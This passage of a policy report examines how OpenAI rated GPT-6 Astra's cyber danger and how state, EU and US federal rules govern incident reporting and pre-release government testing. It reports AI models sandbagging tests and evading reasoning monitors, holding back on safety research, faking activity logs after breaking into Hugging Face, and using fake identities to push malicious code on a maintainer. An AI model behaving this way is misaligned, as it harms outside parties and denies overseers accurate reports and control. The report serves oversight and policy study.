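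It is debatable whether this meets the definition, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI probably rated Astra's danger slightly too high, which is safer than rating it too low because tests tend to understate what a model can do.

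### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer, for different reasons. The best-known pause lasted two weeks and followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. It stopped reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model is rewarded for good results, on the newest models intended for release. Because of the possible Critical rating, OpenAI also suspended internal work with Astra from August 7 unless the work met its new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of these tasks were still on hold on August 18. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

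This may not be what OpenAI had promised. The 2025 framework says that at the Critical level the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework does not specify those safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical models. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and in August 2026 it announced a revision (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But it then rated and released Astra using the 2025 definition, and its *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

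In OpenAI's favour, it did slow down, and it estimated that monitoring, only one of the new controls, added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But within the same few weeks, the company both settled what a Critical model required and decided that Astra met the requirement, so outsiders had no earlier standard against which to check that decision.

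### Safeguards and staged release

The safeguards had to address both people misusing Astra and Astra acting on its own. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more firmly. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would be poor protection because an attacker can try many times, so separate programs check conversations and block dangerous answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Four outside companies looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

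OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face break-in by giving it very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat, which was to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra. A monitor reads the model's written reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation, but it runs while the model is working, so some harm may occur before it steps in. For some customers who connect their own software to Astra, the system can send an alert but cannot pause the work automatically.

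OpenAI staged the release by type of use. The public got Astra with all the cyber restrictions. A small group of testers was the first to get access for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to widen that access through Daybreak Blue.

### What the rating left out

OpenAI published the definition of Astra's risk level, most of the test results and some awkward findings, including that Irregular did not see Astra break into a hardened target. It withheld the names of the products Astra had broken into and the details of the attacks, which is sensible while the flaws may still be unfixed. It published only a summary of its safeguards report.

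For a government, the most important omission from the published summary is the size of the remaining risk. The summary reports the company's judgment that the safeguards are sufficient but gives no probability of severe harm, so officials cannot tell whether Astra met the company's standard easily or barely. OpenAI appears to have more precise estimates, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes estimating both the probability and the severity of harm from cyberattacks. OpenAI could share such estimates with a government in confidence.

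A finding that a model falls below a danger threshold, as Astra did for some risks, is reliable only if the model did its best in the tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly did badly on purpose. The UK government's testers also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring.

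Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they are not evidence that it hides its abilities without being told to. The tests hardly affect the cyber rating, which is already at the top of the scale, but they weaken the findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI research. The AI research finding rests partly on a test in which Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, a score the company judged to be below the High level.

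### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

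The Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical level for such behaviour. OpenAI treats good alignment as one of the safeguards, since a capable model that stays within its instructions is less likely to do harm on its own. A successor that behaves worse can therefore carry more residual risk than GPT-6 Astra even if its capability rating is the same. A government that looked only at capability ratings would have focused on the model OpenAI considered fit for release, and could have missed the reason for holding back its successor.

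OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that a developer's internal checks can stop a valuable product. The company did release smaller models from the 6.1 series, and then GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Developers usually publish their detailed safety reports when they release a model, so the public knows far less about GPT-6.1 Astra than about GPT-6.2 Astra, which passed its tests. A model that fails its tests still exists on the company's servers, and officials planning for emergencies have more reason to ask about it than about one that passed.

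### Why ratings from different companies do not match

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they share several features, including conditions for halting development and plans for updating the rules, but stressed that each policy is unique.

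| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that undermines human control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Separate thresholds for each danger | One or more "critical capability levels" for most dangers |
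| Main requirement | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Regular public reports on overall risk | An approved argument that the model is safe to release |
| Does a level stop development? | Yes, at Critical, until the company has specified suitable safeguards | Only under conditions that depend on rivals | Not automatically |

Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattack. An Anthropic model could therefore match Astra's hacking skills without reaching any of the policy's levels, even if Anthropic restricted it for other reasons. Officials who compared the two companies' ratings might wrongly conclude that Astra was the more dangerous model.

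Even OpenAI's own documents use different scales. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. Its top level for cyberattack, "Tier 3", is defined almost word for word like the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level. It also has levels for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not rate as a separate danger.

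Test results also vary with the scoring method. On a virology test from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, OpenAI reported a score of 56% for Astra, or 63% if refusals count as correct. SecureBio tested an earlier version of the model, left out the questions it refused, and reported 58%. All three figures are defensible, and all are far above the threshold. If the model scored close to the threshold on another test, the choice of method could decide the rating.

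One remedy is for a single body to run the same tests on every company's models. Common definitions would also help. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI promised to push for compatible international approaches to measuring models' abilities and deciding when to slow or stop development. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to develop guidance on which risks are intolerable.

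### Why developers want flexible thresholds

Every developer can rewrite its own framework, although laws in some places now require developers to publish one. OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends changes, and the company's leadership decides whether to adopt them.

One reason for flexibility is that tests become too easy. OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests because recent models had solved nearly everything in them. If a framework tied its levels permanently to such tests, every new model would soon get the same rating. Researchers also learn more about how attacks work, and a definition that seemed sensible in 2025 may turn out to describe the wrong ability. These are good reasons to change the tests, but weaker reasons to change what happens when a model reaches a level, because the company will be most tempted to make that change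 when a valuable model has just reached one.

CSET observes that companies may feel pressure to release models that cross their thresholds if rivals, including Chinese ones, are likely to release similar models anyway. Holding back one model does little to protect the public if an equally capable one is freely available.

OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its own requirements for a danger if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition would still allow OpenAI's safeguards to fall to just above those of the least careful company in the industry. The rating of OpenAI's model would stay the same, so a government that tracked only ratings would not notice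 the weaker safeguards.

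## What developers must report to governments, and how quickly

When OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026, that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, no US state law required it to tell an official that week. The company voluntarily published a notice the next day. California has had a reporting law since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. These laws require a prompt report only after an incident, and most of the incidents they list involve death, injury or enormous damage.

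### Frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports

A government usually sees a developer's safety framework first, because the company writes it before it knows what a particular model can do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to post their frameworks online, so officials read the same version as the public. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full text for five years. Officials can learn from the framework which dangers the company tests for, but nothing about the model it is currently testing.

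Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework also faces a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level some legal force in California. It also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break. A company that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could relax a rule, release a model, and explain the change weeks later. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and that the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

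Assessments of particular models reach the government in two ways. A company that offers a model to customers must publish a summary of its risk assessment, including the results and the role of outside testers. It can publish this on the day of release, which leaves officials no time to prepare. A company that uses a model internally must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. This summary is the state's most likely source of warning before customers have the model, but it is due only every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. CNAS estimated that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones, so a model could go from first internal use to general release between two summaries.

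Incident reports go to the same office and are exempt from California's public records law. The state's form only has to ask for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Each year from 2027, the office must publish anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Employees can also warn governments. If staff who manage these risks tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, SB 53 forbids the developer to punish them. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the protection applies even if nobody has been hurt.

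### How the laws compare

New York's RAISE Act (final text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) copy most of California's definitions. All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

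The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must also give the European AI Office its framework and a safety report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale in Europe, but can limit what it publishes to summaries. The AI Office therefore gets more detail than California's government, which has to work from the published versions. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

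| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations; more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
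| Reportable incidents | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with weights; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
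| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

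In the three states, a 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police.

The worst gap in the state laws concerns stolen model weights. In the theft scenario that Wasil and colleagues imagined, none of the three states would require the company to report the theft until somebody had been injured or killed, or the model had done catastrophic damage. By then the government would have lost time it could have used to look for the copy or warn likely targets. The European code requires companies to report theft of weights within five days.

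The state penalties apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold must report incidents, but faces no penalty under these acts if it doesn't. Even for large developers, the penalties are small. New York's original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The final text reduced these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

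New York and Illinois improve on California in some practical ways. Both require large developers to give the state the names of three people to answer official inquiries, which should save time in an emergency. New York's office can also ask for more information by writing new rules, and it may share the confidential summaries about internal models with other governments. California and Illinois expressly allow their officials to forward incident reports to the federal government, but not those summaries. This limit is strange because federal agencies have most of the expertise on threats to national security. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also find such restrictions confusing, since the summaries are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security.

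### Which laws are in force

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, and it takes effect the same day as the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law does not require developers to have a published framework or an independent annual audit until 2028. The European duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the AI Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to fine their developers from August 2026.

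No federal law has displaced the state laws. A White House executive order seeks to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, IAPP reported, but it cannot repeal them, so they stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. In June two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026). Their plan would have developers report incidents to CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, with penalties of $1 million per violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry objections to the plan's audits. The two members later introduced the part of the draft on audits and transparency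 reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

If the federal government adopts reporting rules at least as strict as California's, the state can let developers follow those instead. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, though New York would still want copies of the reports.

### Reporting a danger before it does harm

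The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes a routine for reporting AI models' dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, as soon as somebody discovers them, even if they have not yet hurt anybody. Software security already has a similar routine. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, sometimes through a coordinator, and keeps quiet until the maker has had time to fix it.

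A developer, a government tester or an independent researcher could make the finding. Developers of advanced models would have to report their test results, and others could do so voluntarily. The reports would go to an office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The office would sort them and send each one to a working group led by the agency with the most expertise in that danger. In the proposal's example, a company finds that its model can break into simulated computer systems. The office alerts CISA, the cyber defence agency, which confirms the finding and hires the developer to look for the same weaknesses in real infrastructure so that operators can repair them.

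The Federation estimated that the office would initially cost $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 a report. This is cheap if even one report gives power companies a month's notice of a serious threat. The proposal assumed that the bureau was already receiving test results under Executive Order 14110, but that channel no longer exists because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Federation had foreseen that a new administration might undo the order and had asked Congress to write the reporting duty into law.

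The comparison with software flaws is helpful but imperfect. A software maker can usually fix a flaw for everyone with one patch, but no single patch can protect the thousands of different systems that a model is able to attack. The warning therefore has to reach many more people and is more likely to leak. The developer will also often be the one that discovers the model's ability, and it may lose a product launch by reporting it. By July 8, OpenAI had told the software company JFrog about a flaw that OpenAI's models had exploited, but there was no comparable routine for telling the government that the models could find and exploit such flaws.

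The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would create a duty of this kind. A developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department after it knew, or reasonably believed, that something reportable had happened. The list includes:

- abilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important systems or the making of weapons of mass destruction;
- evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research without prompting, if this could have serious implications for security;
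- attempts by a model to deceive its operators, evade oversight or gain unauthorised access;
- theft of weights, and attempted thefts with a credible chance of success;
- near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented serious danger.

The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the act covers. It would have to set a shorter reporting deadline for imminent or ongoing dangers, and tell congressional leaders about those dangers within 48 hours of receiving a report. It could demand records, summon witnesses and impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. SB 53 gives no such powers to a state emergency office that receives a four-line report.

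For GPT-6 Astra, the reporting deadline would have depended on how "reasonably believes" is interpreted. If OpenAI's inability to rule out the Critical level on August 6 counted as a reasonable belief, its report would have been due on August 13, three weeks before the release. If only the confirmed rating of September 1 counted, the report would have been due on September 8, five days after the release. The definition of a reportable ability is broader than OpenAI's Critical level, so the duty might well have started before August. Requiring developers to report whenever they cannot rule out a dangerous ability would make clear when the duty begins, and would match how companies make these ratings.

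To make honest reporting safer for companies, the bill would bar governments from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Agencies could still use the information to prevent or reduce a danger to national security or public safety. These provisions could conflict if a company reported a dangerous model and the government then ordered it to delay the release. The company might argue that the government was using the report to regulate it, while the government would say that it was preventing harm. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over this by stating which orders the government may base on a report. Whether the government has the power to give such an order is a separate question.

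Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill, H.R. 9477, on June 25 and described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9477 (119th)* (2026) lists it as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. Moran also sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require incident reports too, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

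### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models began their intrusion into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose it was. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21. A week later, OpenAI (2026) updated that disclosure to add that the models had also used accounts on four other services and that it was notifying the owners directly. None of the state AI laws requires a developer to tell the victims.

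| Rule | Did it cover the break-in? | Last day to report, counting from July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to a state official | August 4 |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, had they been in force | Doubtful, because they use California's definition | July 23 |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, for the released model | July 25 |
| House reporting bill, had it been law | Probably, if the Commerce Department had designated the models | July 27 |

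OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the attack before any of these dates. It also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Reporting laws matter most when the victim hasn't noticed an attack, but in this case Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long.

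Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, which excludes three of the law's four categories of reportable incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

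KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether its models would deceive the company and attack a bystander. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the models had deceived anyone, because OpenAI had published so little. The evidence of deception is now stronger. According to Mission Local, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported in late August that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. The increase in catastrophic risk is still the hardest condition to meet, since a break-in that caused little harm falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A court could reasonably decide either way, so Snow's answer was probably too confident, and he gave it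 before the faked logs became public knowledge.

Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that a company may need a full investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive or the risk had risen, although a report is meant to start that investigation. They would have companies report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or reveal a security failure. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. This is a fair concern, because officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But a model attacking an outside company without being told to is rare enough to justify a short report.

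The break-in also shows that a short deadline achieves little if the reporting period starts late. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed that models in training had reached the internet against the company's rules. The security team opened an incident over related activity on July 5, but the leaders responsible did not understand how far the problem went. OpenAI missed several such signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The House bill would require developers to report this kind of unauthorised access. If the team's knowledge counted as the company's, a report would have been due in early June, more than a month before the intrusion. If the period had started on July 5, the deadline would have been July 12, a day too late. Under New York's RAISE Act, the period starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief, but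 the act does not specify who in a company of thousands has to learn them.

In Europe, what a developer must report depends partly on which model was responsible, because the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the incident, was already a product. The research prototype that did most of the damage was never meant for release and may have been outside the act. If so, the regulator would have been entitled to a report about GPT-5.6 Sol but not about the prototype.

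Because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could also limit what outsiders examined. METR and Redwood Research reviewed 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which may reveal more. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

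### Anthropic's four disclosures

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. These dates do not show whether Anthropic would have met a legal deadline, because such a deadline runs from when the incident is discovered.

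Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. The legal answer is clearer here than in OpenAI's case because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the category for deceptive models would be hard to apply. New York and Illinois use the same wording. The European code might have required reports within five days if the breaches were serious enough and the models were on the European market.

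The House bill covers unauthorised access, but it exempts behaviour that arises solely in a test designed to produce it, if the model is not in public use and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in public use. Anthropic could argue that its test was designed to produce hacking. A regulator could answer that the test called for attacks on imaginary targets, and that a model which ignores signs that its target is real may do the same when working for a customer. The regulator has the better argument, but the Commerce Department could avoid this dispute by making any unauthorised entry into a real outside system reportable, whatever the purpose of the test.

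## How governments test a developer's rating

A developer's report contains the company's own view of its model. Before deciding whether to restrict the model, officials will want someone outside the company to test it. In the United States, developers take part in these tests voluntarily, under rules that the White House has kept secret. The UK government's testers publish more, including a December 2026 check of two models that OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cyberattack.

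### What testers need

Testers need to try the model without its safeguards to check the capability rating, and with them to check how much risk remains. Officials who test only the public version may mistake the model's refusals for a lack of ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the government's science department, can switch off developers' filters because the companies treat it as a trusted partner, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

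The developer's own evidence is nearly as useful to testers as the model itself. For example, an outsider who had only GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could not have known that some of the answers had probably been in the model's training data. Testers also need experts who can build a realistic target and judge whether an attack is new. Governments have an advantage over companies on classified subjects such as nuclear weapons.

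Building a good test takes far longer than running it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building its hardest hacking test and four days running it on GPT-6.2 Astra. A government that starts building tests when a warning arrives will probably finish after the model is in use.

### What a short test can establish

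A success in a test is much more informative than a failure. If a model breaks into a well-built replica of a company's network, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or they may have been unlucky. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of 20. A test of 12 attempts would find nothing 54% of the time, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of getting in.

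Difficulty labels such as "hard" can also mislead. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on 63% of Irregular's Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Since Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Officials who set a threshold at one of these levels could get odd results.

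A model may also hold back during a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that the company's monitors mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). Astra completed about 10% of matched coding tasks when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as improving the model's abilities. A government's test of dangerous abilities can look a lot like safety research. There is no sign that Astra held back in the UK's hacking tests, which it passed, but a low score from Astra on a test for some other danger would be less reassuring.

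It is harder still to test how a model will behave when nobody has told it to do harm. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never tried to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol often had. But in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests before the release, Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

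Both results may be right, because the scenarios differed and the institute had turned off the filters that block such attacks. The institute also used language models to simulate the whole environment, and Astra may have behaved differently if it detected the simulation. Still, an official who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have been far too confident that the problem was solved. This is one of the better arguments for a second tester, even when the developer is honest and competent.

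### When a test becomes an incident

Government testers can also cause the kind of incident they are trying to prevent. On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems during a hacking test. The institute had run the test 122 times on seven models, with filters off and internet access available. It found that an AI agent had acted against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

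In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but it conceded that several cases had come close to causing harm. Some of the instructions had misled the agent into believing it could not solve the task by permitted means. The institute could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

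The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding monitors that can block an agent during a test. The incident may also make developers more cautious about giving outsiders unfiltered models. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would review its procedures for third-party testing after the UK institute and Irregular both told it that models had exceeded their limits. Some caution is sensible, but if companies withhold unfiltered models, governments will lose the access that makes their tests useful.

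### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the main US order on pre-release testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Its third section gave officials 60 days to set up both a classified process for measuring how well models can hack and a voluntary arrangement for developers to submit their models.

The classified process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cyber defence agency CISA, and others. Officials can share their assessments with developers. The threshold concerns only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would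 not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

Under the voluntary arrangement, a developer can ask whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. A company that offered only two days would still comply with the order. The period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, so the government's findings could affect even a limited release. The section does not cover use inside the company, where engineers may have been running the model for weeks.

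By its own terms, the section also does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. However, another part of the order preserves agencies' powers under existing laws. The government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month.

The signed order was weaker than earlier versions. An early draft would have made the vetting mandatory, and a draft Trump abandoned in May had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The cut to 30 days probably matters less for testing than for repairs. Testers with a benchmark ready can learn a lot in a month, as the UK's four-day test suggests. Operators of hospitals and power grids need longer to fix the flaws a model exposes. They could do some of this after the 30 days, while only trusted partners have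 the model, but the order sets no minimum length for that stage.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the arrangement could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money and does not make clear who will do the technical work. If a government collects sensitive details about every leading model, foreign spies can look for them all in one place.

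### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

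On August 4, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

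Three unnamed people familiar with the framework told Politico that it exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). One practical reason for an exemption is that open models are less capable than the best American products. Another is that a Chinese developer is unlikely to hand its model to the NSA for inspection.

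But the NSA's threshold should already leave out weak models, so a separate exemption affects only open models strong enough to cross it. Testing before release matters most for those models, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Such models may arrive soon. The UK institute estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap holds, an ability that the government thought worth a month of private testing could be available in an untested, freely downloadable model within a year. The exemption looks like a mistake, at least for American developers, whom the government could easily invite to take part.

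In early September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps the largest companies, because smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the briefings. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still unpublished on September 10, and it appears to have remained unpublished since.

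At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes this as a continuation of self-regulation. The government could use audits to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but it would still need to test the model.

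### The American and British testers

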